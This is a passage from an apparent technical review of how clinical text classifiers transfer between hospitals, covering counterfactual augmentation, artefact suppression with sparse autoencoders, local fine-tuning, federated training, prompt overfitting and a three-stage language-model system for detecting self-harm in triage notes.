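The test on medical conditions is less external than it seems. Feder and colleagues list Partners, the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center and the US Department of Veterans Affairs as the sources of the 2010 notes. But the organisers' *Announcement of Data Release and Call for Participation* (i2b2, 2010) lists Partners, Pittsburgh and Beth Israel Deaconess, with the Beth Israel notes drawn from the MIMIC II database. MIMIC II is the predecessor of MIMIC-III, so some test notes come from the training hospital and may concern patients in the training set.

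The size of the overlap depends on which version of the data the experiment used. Jiang, Sanger and Liu (2019), in *Combining Contextualized Embeddings and Prior Knowledge for Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, report that the distributors later removed Pittsburgh's notes, cutting the set from 826 notes to 426. *Semantic Modeling for Exposomics with Exploratory Evaluation in Clinical Context* used 73 Beth Israel Deaconess summaries from the 2010 set, so at least a sixth of the reduced version comes from the hospital that supplied MIMIC's data.

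This overlap probably reduced the measured gain. Counterfactual augmentation did not improve scores on MIMIC-III notes, so the Beth Israel Deaconess notes in the test set would have diluted the improvement on the others. The original model's loss in transfer is also likely to be larger than it appears on the mixed test set, but the scores are not broken down by hospital.

Outside medicine, Feder and colleagues tested the rewriting version on restaurant reviews, using GPT-4 to rewrite them. They selected reviews so that mentioning the food correlated with the rating in the training set but not in the test set. Accuracy was 0.64 with the original reviews, 0.62 with plain augmentation, 0.68 with reweighting and 0.75 with counterfactual reviews. Counterfactual augmentation added 2,537 reviews and plain augmentation added 1,000, so part of the difference between them may come from the amount of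 added data.

Other researchers use "counterfactual" for the opposite kind of edit, which changes a few words to flip the label and leaves the rest of the text alone. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) attributes the modest benefit of such edits to what it calls myopia, in which a model learns to look only at the edited words and neglects other genuine evidence. Adding two training constraints improved performance on new kinds of text by 1.0% to 5.9% in two non-clinical tasks. Editing the style and keeping the label, as Feder and colleagues do, should carry less risk of myopia because the clinical evidence stays the same.

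### Removing template features from inside the model

A more recent method, Concept-guided Artifact Suppression Tuning (CAST), needs no record of who wrote each note. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, look for template and formatting features inside a language model and subtract them during fine-tuning.

CAST relies on a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild the language model's internal numbers for each token as a sum of a few features, here 64 out of 8,192. Ideally each feature corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as kidney failure or a line break. Mu and Chen trained their autoencoders on 200,000 MIMIC notes.

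Another language model then read the ten passages that activated each feature most strongly, described the feature and judged whether it was relevant to a patient's risk of death. Mu and Chen ran this step three times and suppressed a feature only if all three runs classed it as a formatting or de-identification artefact unrelated to death. About half of the features that at least one run classed as artefacts met this standard. The suppressed features include ones for line breaks, tick-box marks such as "( x ) yes", list separators, and the placeholders that replace names and dates in MIMIC.

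During fine-tuning, CAST corrects the internal numbers h of each token t:

$$\tilde h_t=h_t-\sum_{j\in\text{artefacts}}z_{t,j}\,W_j$$

Here z is how strongly feature j is active at that token, and W is the feature's direction, a list of numbers as long as h. The layers up to this point stay frozen, and the layers above are trained on the corrected numbers. Any clinical information that the autoencoder does not capture passes through unchanged, along with everything else it misses.

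Mu and Chen tested CAST on predicting death within 30 days of discharge, using 49,832 intensive-care discharge notes from MIMIC-IV, about 3.7% of which were positive. They used two medical language models, ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer, the second of which reads longer texts. In each, they suppressed features at layer 8 or layer 11. They compared CAST with ordinary fine-tuning and with deleting the visible artefacts from the text. They also tested the MIMIC-IV models on 42,548 notes from MIMIC-III, without further training. The table gives PR AUC for one of the three kinds of autoencoder they tried.

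| Model and layer | Ordinary, MIMIC-IV | Artefacts deleted from text, MIMIC-IV | CAST, MIMIC-IV | Ordinary, MIMIC-III | CAST, MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, 11 | 0.231 | 0.245 | 0.246 | 0.263 | 0.274 |
| ClinicalBERT, 8 | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.236 | 0.252 | 0.270 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 11 | 0.265 | 0.265 | 0.270 | 0.279 | 0.281 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 8 | 0.243 | 0.230 | 0.236 | 0.277 | 0.270 |

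CAST was usually a little better than ordinary fine-tuning, but the evidence is weak. Mu and Chen tested eight comparisons of PR AUC on MIMIC-IV, and none was statistically significant. F1 rose significantly in five of the eight when every model used a threshold of 0.5, but in none of them when each model used the threshold that worked best on validation notes. All runs used the same random seed, so the tests don't account for random variation between training runs.

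Mu and Chen also stress better calibration, but all the models were badly calibrated to begin with. The training loss gives positive notes about 26 times the weight of negative ones, which inflates predicted risks as oversampling does. CAST's best Brier score (the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, where lower is better) was 0.051, while predicting a 3.6% risk for every test patient would have scored 0.035.

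The strongest support for the idea comes from an experiment by Mu and Chen on ClinicalBERT. Blocking features related to death lowered PR AUC and F1, while blocking the same number of artefact features raised both.

CAST's effect at a second hospital is unknown. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV both come from Beth Israel Deaconess, and Mu and Chen say they do not regard MIMIC-III as a test of distribution shift, although its notes come from an earlier record system with different templates. The datasets also overlap from 2008 to 2012, so some MIMIC-III test notes may describe patients from the training set.

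The published list of influential features also suggests that some local cues survived the filter. In ClinicalBERT, the listed feature that pushed predictions most strongly towards death was a "soft" abdomen, which is a normal finding. The paper's main table describes another feature as a flare-up of chronic lung disease, but the sample passage in the appendix, which includes a temperature above 101.5, worsening pain and drainage, reads like standard advice on when to call the doctor.

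The strongest sign of low risk was the phrase "activity status : ambulatory - independent", which looks like a fixed field in the hospital's discharge form. Walking unaided is good evidence that a patient will survive the month, so the filter was right to keep the phrase. At a hospital whose form lacks the field, a doctor might write "walking well" instead, and the classifier would have to treat that as the same evidence.

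## Training on notes from the receiving hospital or from several hospitals

Reweighting, counterfactual notes and CAST are all meant to remove the development hospital's peculiarities using its own notes. A developer who can get notes from other hospitals can train on those instead. The four main procedures differ in what they require from the receiving hospital.

| Procedure | Training starts from | The receiving hospital supplies |
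|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | Nothing, or a general language model | Many labelled notes |
| Fine-tuning a transferred classifier | The development hospital's finished classifier | A few labelled notes |
| Continued pretraining | A general language model | Many unlabelled notes |
| Pooled or federated training | Nothing, or a general language model | Labelled notes if it takes part, otherwise nothing |

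Retraining from scratch discards the transferred classifier, so it needs the most labels. The Melbourne team needed six years of regional notes to match the original score.

Fine-tuning keeps what the classifier has already learned and adjusts it. For a linear model, the idea amounts to a ridge penalty that pulls each weight towards its old value instead of towards zero:

$$\text{loss on local notes}+\lambda\sum_j\left(w_j-w_j^{\text{old}}\right)^2$$

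Fine-tuning leaves the weight of a word unchanged if the word never occurs in the local notes. If Latrobe supplied 200 notes and none mentioned a Stanley knife, a fine-tuned Melbourne classifier would still treat the phrase as a sign of self-harm, while one trained only on the 200 notes would give it no weight. The fine-tuned classifier also keeps its weight for any Melbourne template phrase that Latrobe never uses, so fine-tuning has to raise the weights of other words to compensate. With a neural network, developers get a similar effect by starting from the old weights, taking small steps and stopping early.

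Continued pretraining needs no labels. A program hides some of the words in each note, as in "multiple superficial [hidden] on left arm", and the model learns to predict them. Because "lacs" and "lacerations" appear in similar contexts, the model comes to represent them similarly. The developer then fine-tunes the model on labelled notes, which can all come from the development hospital.

Pooling puts labelled notes from several hospitals into one training set. Where the law or hospital policy forbids that, federated training keeps the notes where they are. A central server sends the current model to every hospital, each hospital trains it for a while on its own notes and returns the new weights, and the server averages them and starts another round. In the standard version, hospitals with more notes count for more:

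$$w=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}\,w_k$$

Here n is the number of notes at hospital k and N is the total. If a hospital with 3,000 notes returns a weight of 0.4 for "panadol" and one with 1,000 notes returns 1.6, the new shared weight is 0.7.

### Fine-tuning on a few local notes

The most detailed evidence on small local samples comes from programs that mark words in notes, such as names to remove or features of a tumour, rather than classifiers of whole notes. In *Transferability of Neural Network Clinical De-identification Systems* (2021), Lee, Dobbins and colleagues moved a de-identification program, which finds names, dates and other identifying details, between Partners HealthCare in Boston and the University of Washington. In *A Cross-institutional Evaluation on Breast Cancer Phenotyping NLP Algorithms* (2023), Zhou, Wang and colleagues moved CancerBERT, a BERT model for eight features of breast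 cancer such as stage and tumour size, from the University of Minnesota to the Mayo Clinic. The table gives F1 scores at the receiving hospital.

| Task and direction | Transferred unchanged | Trained on local labels only | Transferred, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying details, Boston → Washington | 0.785 | 0.911 | 0.917 |
| Identifying details, Washington → Boston | 0.739 | 0.886 | 0.893 |
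| Breast cancer features, Minnesota → Mayo | 0.864 | 0.932 | 0.925 |

The programs scored 0.07 to 0.15 below the same-hospital benchmark, and fine-tuning recovered nearly all of that loss or slightly more than all of it. But when the receiving hospital has plenty of labels, the transferred program adds little. Washington had 800 labelled training notes, and starting from the Boston program instead of from scratch raised F1 by only 0.006.

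Pretraining on another hospital's notes helps more when there are fewer local labels. Lee and colleagues estimate that reaching an F1 of 0.90 at Washington takes about 300 local notes from scratch, but 50 to 150 after pretraining on the Boston notes. Hartman, Howell and colleagues (2020), in *Customization scenarios for de-identification of clinical notes*, found the same pattern with a program trained on Boston records of diabetic patients. Further training on about 80 labelled names from discharge summaries improved it, but beyond about 500 names, a program trained only on the summaries did as well as the adapted one.

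The Mayo result is weaker evidence for transfer than it seems. The Mayo-only model, which used no Minnesota labels, did slightly better than the fine-tuned Minnesota model. Both learned from the same roughly 100 labelled Mayo documents, but the Mayo-only model had also gone through continued pretraining on about five million Mayo documents. Zhou and colleagues' fine-tuning of the Minnesota model avoided the need for those five million documents and the computing time, but it required just as much labelling at Mayo. Fine-tuning also lowered F1 for tumour site from 0.71 to 0.60 on exact matches, though F1 rose slightly when partial matches counted.

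Transfer may have worked fairly well here because doctors describe tumours in much the same words everywhere, whereas descriptions of self-harm vary much more. The cosine similarity between the two hospitals' texts was 0.54 overall and 0.91 for the cancer features alone.

These label counts don't apply to classifiers that label whole notes. A discharge summary in the Hartman dataset contains about nine names, so 80 names come from roughly nine summaries. A triage note has only one label, and at Latrobe 98% of those labels are negative.

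A developer can sometimes add a rule instead of training on local notes. When Hartman and colleagues moved a program from discharge summaries to radiology reports, it found only 66% of the identifying details. Of the 597 it missed, 577 were seven-digit record numbers at the top of the reports. One extra rule for these numbers raised recall to 99%. Reading a sample of errors before labelling hundreds of notes takes little time, and here it would have revealed the problem in minutes.

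### Pooled or local training at four New York hospitals

The best test on whole notes comes from Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024). In *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, they studied ClinicLLM, a BERT-type model with 109 million parameters, trained on 7.2 million notes from one New York health system. They fine-tuned it to predict from the doctor's admission note whether a patient would be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. The test notes came from the second half of 2021 and from patients who were not in the training data.

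They compared four ways of choosing the fine-tuning notes:

- global: all 161,773 notes from the system's four hospitals
- local: only the notes from the hospital in question
- similarity-matched: for the two smallest hospitals, notes from anywhere in the system that resembled theirs
- cluster-based: four groups of similar notes, with a separate model for each group

The table gives ROC AUC at each hospital.

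| Hospital | Its own training notes | Global | Local | Similarity-matched | Cluster-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,275 | 0.746 | 0.740 | not tested | 0.700 |
| 2 | 51,545 | 0.730 | 0.732 | not tested | 0.665 |
| 3 | 4,502 | 0.699 | 0.716 | 0.679 | 0.703 |
| 4 | 3,451 | 0.512 | 0.572 | 0.500 | 0.505 |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that local fine-tuning works best, with gains of 0.25% to 11.74% that are largest where data are scarce. These percentages are relative to the global score and exclude Hospital 1, where the score fell by 0.87%. The absolute changes were −0.007, +0.002, +0.017 and +0.060.

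The gain at Hospital 4 is the only large one, and it is uncertain. The paper doesn't give the number of test notes per hospital, but if Hospital 4's share was the same as in training, it had about 440, with about 60 readmissions. The standard error of a ROC AUC with that sample is about 0.04. Even after the gain, the ROC AUC there is only 0.572, so the model is still nearly useless at that hospital. At Hospitals 2 and 3, PR AUC fell slightly while ROC AUC rose.

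Local tuning had a clearer effect on calibration. At Hospital 3, the average gap between predicted and observed risk fell from 0.27 to 0.08, and at Hospital 4 it fell from 0.42 to 0.22. Adjusting the global model's probabilities using a few hundred local notes might have achieved much of this improvement without retraining.

The other two strategies had little chance of working. The similarity threshold was so loose that it let in more than 100,000 notes for each small hospital, about two thirds of the pool. The clusters mostly separated patients by age and illness, and each contained a similar mix of hospitals, so training on a cluster reduced the amount of data without making the data any more specific to the hospital.

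All four hospitals supplied notes for both the pretraining and the global fine-tuning, so the experiment compares pooled with local training but doesn't measure how a classifier performs at a hospital whose notes it wasn't trained on. Rahman and colleagues also didn't try the obvious combination of fine-tuning on all the notes and then continuing on the local ones.

### Does unlabelled local text help?

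Two studies seem to disagree about whether it matters which hospital's text a model is pretrained on. Agarwal, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of hospital-specific domain adaptation on BERT-based models to classify neuroradiology reports*, say that continued pretraining on a hospital's own text should be best practice. Bear Don’t Walk, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Clinically relevant pretraining is all you need*, found no significant difference between models pretrained on text from different hospitals.

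Agarwal and colleagues classified MRI head reports as normal or abnormal at two London hospital trusts, King's College Hospital and Guy's and St Thomas'. Two neuroradiologists labelled 2,724 King's reports and 283 Guy's reports, and a third settled disagreements. All 2,179 labelled training reports came from King's. The team fine-tuned eight published BERT models in three versions: as published, after continued pretraining on 108,726 unlabelled King's reports, and after continued pretraining on 194,467 reports from both trusts. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity.

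| Classifier | King's | Guy's and St Thomas' |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word counts | 92.6% | 92.3% |
| BERT models as published (mean of eight) | 95.3% | 91.8% |
| With King's text | 96.8% | 94.9% |
| With text from both trusts | 97.0% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3.0 70B, prompted with six examples | 97.1% | 94.0% |

Continued pretraining improved scores and narrowed the gap between the two trusts from 3.6 points to 1.5. Most of the improvement at Guy's came from King's text, which on its own raised the score at Guy's by 3.2 points, more than twice the gain at King's. Adding Guy's own 85,741 reports raised the score by another 0.6 points (95% interval from just below 0 to 1.2). When the researchers varied the amount of text, the number of reports explained nearly all of the difference in scores, and it hardly mattered whether they came from one trust or both.

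The models had to learn how British neuroradiologists write MRI head reports, and they could learn that from either trust's reports, so "hospital-specific" is a misleading name for what worked. On the King's test, a general model needed only about 5,600 King's reports to match a model pretrained on 4.4 million American radiology reports of all kinds. On the Guy's test, it needed about 12,300 King's reports.

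At Guy's, the best BERT average beat Llama, which had no local training, by only 1.5 points, or about four of the 283 test reports. The word-count model lost almost no performance between the trusts and matched the unadapted BERT models at Guy's. This result favours simple models, but the Oxford prescription study did not find the same.

Bear Don't Walk and colleagues continued pretraining PubMedBERT separately on intensive-care notes from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, intensive-care notes from Columbia University's hospital in New York, and general notes from Columbia, using about 255 million tokens each time. They then fine-tuned and tested each model at both hospitals, on diagnosis codes and on social factors such as smoking and housing. The three clinical models beat the general-purpose models in three of the four comparisons and tied in the fourth, but did not differ meaningfully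 from one another. One of those comparisons had only 56 test notes, so it could have missed a real difference.

The London and Columbia studies seem to conflict because they made different comparisons. The main London result compares extra clinical text with none, while the Columbia study compares clinical text from one hospital with clinical text from another. Both studies roughly support the conclusion that it matters little whether the text comes from the hospital where the classifier will work. The large gain in London probably came from matching the type of document, since even the models pretrained on intensive-care notes or American radiology reports had been trained on few documents like the London ones.

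Hartman and colleagues found that the number of notes can matter more than how closely they match the target. When they replaced their program's general word representations with ones learned from two million MIMIC notes, recall of names in nursing notes rose from 92.9% to 95.5%. With representations learned only from 223,000 nursing notes, a closer match, recall was 91.0%, mainly because too many words were missing from them.

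Neither study establishes how the receiving hospital's unlabelled text affects a classifier developed elsewhere. The London study did not test Guy's text alone, and the Columbia study always fine-tuned and tested at the same hospital. Unlabelled text also can't break the link between a local phrase and the label, so a model that represents the receiving hospital's vocabulary well will still learn to rely on the development hospital's safety-plan line during fine-tuning.

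### Pooling notes from several hospitals

Labelled notes from a second hospital can break that link, provided they contradict it. In the example of the mental health nurse, the odds of self-harm were 78 times as high in notes that opened with "Thank you for involving us". Suppose the developer adds 10,000 notes from a hospital where 150 describe self-harm and half of all notes open with the phrase, whatever the patient's problem. The pooled odds ratio is then

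$$\frac{195\times 14{,}295}{5{,}405\times 105}\approx 4.9$$

If nobody at the second hospital uses the phrase, the ratio falls only to about 27, because notes without the phrase provide little evidence of what it means. Pooling notes from a few hospitals can therefore leave a cue largely intact, and it can create a new one if self-harm is more common at one hospital than another.

Pooling notes has produced modest gains. In the de-identification study, programs trained on one set of Boston notes and tested on another had F1 scores from 0.58 to 0.82. Programs trained on two sets together scored 0.79 to 0.82, compared with 0.93 to 0.97 for programs trained on the same kind of notes as the test set. Pooling mostly helped by avoiding reliance on a single bad source. The best single source was the set with the most varied types of note, and on psychiatric notes, training on that set alone worked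 as well as adding another.

All three sets came from Partners HealthCare, so the often-quoted figure of about 80% for training on several sources is for transfer between types of note, not between hospitals. Lee and colleagues also tried two methods that separate what the sources share from what is specific to each. These methods did better than plain pooling on one test set and worse on the other two, though two sources are few for such methods.

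In *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested federated training with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, on marking problems, treatments, tests and drugs in clinical text. The hospitals exchange only LoRA corrections, which amount to about 0.5% of the model's eight billion parameters. An improved version, Fed-MedLoRA+, adapts how these corrections are averaged to differences between the hospitals.

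| Training sources | Test notes | One source (average) | Federated | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III and MTSamples | i2b2 | 0.801 | 0.860 | 0.863 |
| MIMIC-III and MTSamples | Texas | not given here | 0.840 | 0.852 |
| MIMIC-III and MTSamples | Yale | not tested | 0.720 | 0.732 |
| The same plus Texas notes | Yale | not tested | 0.730 | 0.733 |

Federated training, which keeps notes at their own hospitals, scored within about 0.01 of pooled training on every outside test. The gain over a single source, 0.06 on the i2b2 notes, is harder to interpret. Some of those notes come from Beth Israel Deaconess, the source of MIMIC-III, and the combined training set was also larger, so the gain may reflect more data as well as more variety. The Yale test uses notes from a new hospital, but it has only 291 sentences from four patients and no single-source model for comparison.

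Training on more sources did not always help. When Li and colleagues added the Texas notes, Fed-MedLoRA+'s F1 on MIMIC-III fell from 0.850 to 0.803, and the pooled model's fell from 0.856 to 0.840. They suggest the Texas notes introduced a different mix of terms and some annotation errors. Combining the Melbourne and Latrobe notes also lowered the score, so a hospital that joins a shared project can end up with a worse model for its own patients.

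Their comparison of in-hospital scores is biased in favor of federated training. The single-source figure averages models trained on each source and tested on all of them, so the score for MIMIC-III includes a model trained without any MIMIC-III notes. The average therefore doesn't show whether the shared model beats one trained on a hospital's own notes, which a hospital needs to know before deciding whether to join.

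Simulated federations can also give misleading results. *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* includes a test with ten sites, but the sites are random divisions of the pooled notes. *Federated Learning for ICD Classification with Lightweight Models and Pretrained Embeddings* (2025) divides the MIMIC-IV notes, which all come from one Boston hospital, among 20 simulated participants. Such experiments test whether the averaging works, but not whether it works when hospitals differ.

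Federated training does not fully remove the privacy problem, because weights can reveal information about the notes used in training. Li and colleagues added random noise to the weights before sending them. A little noise hardly changed F1, but ten times as much lowered it by about five points.

### What local labels cost

The Melbourne team needed up to 20 person-hours per 1,000 notes, so a small local sample is practical. The last column uses Latrobe's self-harm rate of 1.7%.

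| Labelled notes | Person-hours | Expected self-harm notes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 3 |
| 600 | 12 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 85 |

Longer documents take far longer to label. The London neuroradiologists spent six months labelling about 3,000 reports, partly because they had to revise their definition of "abnormal" five times.

When a label is rare, random notes are nearly all negative, but the transferred classifier can help the developer choose which notes to label. Rozova and colleagues report that their classifier gives fewer than 3% of notes a probability above 0.1. If that holds at Latrobe, at least two fifths of the notes above 0.1 describe self-harm, because the classifier finds 73% of cases at its much higher threshold of 0.32. Labelling 200 of them would take the same four hours and yield 80 or more positives instead of three. The sample would still lack the cases that the classifier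 scores below 0.1, so the developer should add some random notes. Training on such a sample also inflates predicted risks, as oversampling does, so the developer has to correct them.

### A new single-hospital model

Tuning a classifier on the receiving hospital's notes makes it a single-hospital model again. It can learn that hospital's templates and chance patterns from a few hundred notes. Its earlier validation no longer applies, so it needs a new test set of local notes that were not used for tuning.

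ClinicLLM shows how much the choice of those notes matters. At Hospital 4, the global model had a ROC AUC of 0.709 on a random tenth of the notes from the training period and 0.512 on later notes from new patients. The random split was by note, and many patients had several, so the higher score may partly reflect patients the model had seen in training. Similarity-matched tuning raised the score on the random test to 0.748 but slightly lowered it on the later notes, so a hospital with only a random split would have adopted the tuning.

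Staff can check precision quickly. Reading 200 flagged notes takes four hours and, if 71% are correct, gives a 95% interval of about six points either way. Recall takes much longer to estimate because the missed cases are among the thousands of notes that the classifier did not flag. At Latrobe, estimating it to within five points would take almost 300 hours of labelling. Testing a classifier can therefore take many times as much work as tuning it.

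Separate local models also make it harder to compare hospitals. Eight hospitals take part in Victoria's self-harm monitoring system. If each had its own tuned classifier, with its own precision and recall, a higher count at one hospital could mean either more self-harm there or a more sensitive classifier.

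## Large language models as classifiers and as sources of features

Hospitals' counts are hard to compare when each hospital tunes its own classifier. A general language model could avoid this problem, because every hospital could give the same model the same instructions. Such a model has not been trained on any hospital's labels, so it cannot have learned from them to link a nurse's opening phrase with self-harm.

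A zero-shot prompt contains only the instructions and the note, and a few-shot prompt adds a few labelled notes as examples. In both cases the model's weights stay fixed, and its answer depends on its general training and on the prompt.

Large language models learn other shortcuts from their general training, such as the tendency to infer drug use from drinking that Sakib and colleagues measured. That training also doesn't teach them the annotators' rules. *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* gives the example of a patient who has taken ice, heroin and alcohol and scores 8 on the Glasgow Coma Scale. The annotators put such overdoses in a separate alcohol-and-drugs category, so the correct self-harm label is negative. A model can follow that rule only if someone writes it into the prompt or supplies labelled notes.

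### Overfitting a prompt

Developers usually write a prompt, run it on some labelled notes, read the errors and revise the wording. These revisions can give the model a hospital-specific cue that it did not have before. Suppose the model misses several self-harm cases in notes by the mental health nurse, and the developer adds the line "Notes that open with 'Thank you for involving us' usually concern self-harm." The score rises, even on unseen notes from the same hospital, but the line causes false alarms at a hospital where every nurse uses the phrase.

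*TextReg* (2026) calls this prompt distributional overfitting. For a prompt p and new data D′, the gap is

$$\Delta(p;D')=L_{D'}(p)-L_{\text{train}}(p)$$

where L is the average loss. A prompt overfits when revision lowers its loss on the examples used for revising while widening this gap. Such prompts tend to grow longer and to collect narrow instructions, and they can still do well on held-out examples from the original source.

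Small samples are also a problem, because the best of several prompts may have scored highest by chance. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes three attempts to improve prompts for checking AI-written clinical notes. A gain of five to seven points on 20 consultations disappeared on 47 held-out ones. One apparent improvement of 5.2 points reflected eight consultations where the new prompt did better and three where it did worse, a difference that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.23). In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), a non-clinical test, two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right and then differed by ten examples out of 120.

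Larger comparisons suggest that part of the gain is usually real. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) found that 17 automatically edited prompts raised accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 7.9 points on the examples used for tuning and 5.2 points on the test examples. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) found no overfitting after 100 rounds of revision on 30 examples. But the method it tested barely improved on those examples after the first pass and could not learn deliberately wrong labels, so it fitted its training data too weakly to overfit them.

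In clinical text, much of what a prompt adds is the definition of the label. *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* (2026) used language models to find diarrhoea in the notes of patients taking a drug for a rare genetic disorder. Prompts that counted any documented diarrhoea were about 75% accurate, and prompts that required a certain severity were 83% and 84% accurate. About half of the 29 errors the paper examined were disagreements over that severity threshold. If chart reviewers at another hospital count mild diarrhoea, the best prompt there will be different.

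A prompt can also fit one model too closely. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* refined its prompts on GPT-4o and then used them for every model, which it lists as a limitation that biases the comparison towards GPT models. Some developers deliberately tailor prompts to one hospital. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) added one institution's local instructions to prompts that find identifying details in notes. All the test notes came from the same institution, so it is unknown whether the additions help or harm elsewhere.

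As with any other setting, the developer has to test the chosen wording on separate notes. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) refined its prompts on 150 discharge summaries and found that different prompts agreed with each other about as well on 150 others, but prompts can agree on a wrong answer. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* recommends developing a prompt on synthetic notes from one language model and testing it on notes from another. This checks whether the prompt depends on one style of writing, though two language models probably differ less than two hospitals do.

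### A three-stage system for self-harm

The system in *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance* is the successor to the original Melbourne classifier, whose PR AUC fell to 0.78 at Latrobe. It uses a language model to read the text and a small trained classifier to make the final decision. The language model is gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that runs on a single graphics processor inside the hospital's network.

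In the first stage, the model labels each note "yes", "no" or "unsure" for whether it relates to self-harm. It does this three times, and the majority label is used. Notes with a majority of "no" get a final negative label, and the other 5% to 6.5% go on to the second stage.

In the second stage, the model assesses an act on the body, an injury, the method, the timing and the intent in turn, then writes a summary. For each item, it quotes evidence from the note, explains its reasoning and assigns a label. It does this five times per note and again takes a majority vote.

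The third stage is a logistic regression, and it is the only stage that needs labelled training notes. Its inputs are the TF-IDF values of the note's words, a list of 384 numbers from a small sentence model, and the TF-IDF values of the quotations and explanations that the language model wrote about the method and in the summary.

The developers split the Royal Melbourne's development notes from 2012 to 2017 into four parts of about 79,000 notes each. They wrote the first prompt on part one, then tested it and wrote the second prompt on part two. They trained the logistic regression on part three and chose its features and settings on part four. They then froze the system and ran it on notes from three hospitals, including Sunshine Hospital, which serves Melbourne's western suburbs.

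| | Royal Melbourne 2012–2017 | Royal Melbourne 2018–2022 | Latrobe 2012–2017 | Latrobe 2018–2022 | Sunshine 2019–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that describe self-harm | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Recall after stage 1 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.984 | 0.983 | 0.976 |
| Recall after stage 2 | 0.902 | 0.911 | 0.946 | 0.917 | 0.919 |
| Precision after stage 2 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
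| Final precision | 0.840 | 0.853 | 0.813 | 0.801 | 0.710 |
| Final recall | 0.815 | 0.800 | 0.838 | 0.836 | 0.846 |
| Final PR AUC | 0.887 | 0.881 | 0.884 | 0.879 | 0.816 |
| PR AUC of ClinicalBERT, fine-tuned on the notes alone | 0.880 | 0.874 | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.737 |

Recall after the first two zero-shot stages was slightly higher at both outside hospitals than on the Royal Melbourne notes of 2012 to 2017, so the prompts show no sign of overfitting to the hospital where the developers wrote them. Precision was lowest at Sunshine only because self-harm is rarer there. Based on the published figures, the two stages wrongly flagged about 1.7% of negative notes at the Royal Melbourne and 1.5% at Sunshine.

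The language model was a poor classifier on its own, though. Its precision was 0.39 to 0.50, so at least half of its positive predictions were wrong. The logistic regression learned from the labels what the annotators counted as positive, which roughly doubled precision but lowered recall somewhat.

The regression needed fairly few labelled notes because it trained only on those that passed the first screen, about 6% of part three, or some 4,700 notes. At the Melbourne team's rate of 20 hours per 1,000 notes, labelling these would take about 95 hours, compared with almost 1,600 for all of part three.

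### A harder hospital or a failed transfer

At Latrobe the final score was within 0.003 of the Royal Melbourne's. At Sunshine it was 0.071 lower than the Royal Melbourne's, about the same drop as the original classifier had at Latrobe. The developers therefore retrained the third stage on a fifth of Sunshine's notes and tested it on the rest. The retrained version scored 0.824 on this same-hospital benchmark, against 0.816 for the version from the Royal Melbourne.

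About 0.063 of the 0.071 drop remained even with local training, so most of the drop occurred because Sunshine is a harder hospital for this system. Only 0.008 is a loss in transfer, and that could be zero, since each score is uncertain by about 0.015 either way.

Part of the difficulty is that self-harm is less frequent at Sunshine, which by itself would reduce precision from 0.84 to about 0.80 at the Royal Melbourne's recall and false-positive rate. The labels may account for more. When the lead developer read 60 false positives from each hospital, some of those from Sunshine were overdoses with a documented wish to die that the annotators had marked negative, and a local classifier can't learn a rule that the labels don't follow.

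Both versions use prompts written on Royal Melbourne notes, so the benchmark measures only how well the third stage transfers. A prompt refined at Sunshine might have raised both scores. The local version also learned from fewer positives (at most 644, compared with about 1,050), which may make the benchmark a little low.

The transferred and local versions had equal PR AUCs, but they differed in ways that matter for counting cases. At its fixed threshold, the transferred version had a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.85, compared with 0.81 and 0.77 for the local one. The transferred version therefore flagged about 3,070 notes at Sunshine when 2,576 described self-harm, an overcount of 19%, while at the Royal Melbourne it undercounted by 3%. A comparison of the two hospitals' counts would therefore show a difference created by the threshold. Since the two versions rank notes about equally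 well, a higher threshold would remove most of the excess, but choosing it requires some labelled notes from Sunshine.

### Why the extra text helped

ClinicalBERT scored 0.880 at the Royal Melbourne, indistinguishable from the three-stage system's 0.887, but it scored 0.028 lower than that system at Latrobe and 0.079 lower at Sunshine. A developer with only an internal test would have seen no reason to use the language model. Other baselines did worse than ClinicalBERT even on the later Royal Melbourne notes, where logistic regression without the language model's text scored 0.792 and a gradient-boosting model in the style of the original classifier scored 0.836.

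On part four of the development notes, logistic regression on the note's words and sentence numbers had a PR AUC of 0.859. Adding the language model's quotations raised it to 0.879, and adding its explanations instead raised it to 0.897. Quotations keep the nurse's wording, such as "panadol" or "aloe pain killers", whereas explanations restate it in the model's vocabulary, which is much the same at every hospital. This is probably why the explanations help, and it fits the suggestion by Chen and colleagues that if the two hospitals differ mainly in wording, models that depend less on exact wording should close part of the gap.

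The developers also gave the selected features to fine-tuned BERT models, and the best, SciBERT, reached 0.880 against 0.896 for logistic regression. That difference is within measurement error, and the BERT models were trained for only three epochs. Still, a more complex classifier seems to add little once the language model has written out what happened.

The logistic regression still takes the note's own words as input, so it could learn to rely on a template phrase. The developers compared feature sets only on Royal Melbourne notes, where such a phrase would look useful. Testing the model with and without the raw words at Latrobe and Sunshine would show whether they help or hurt there.

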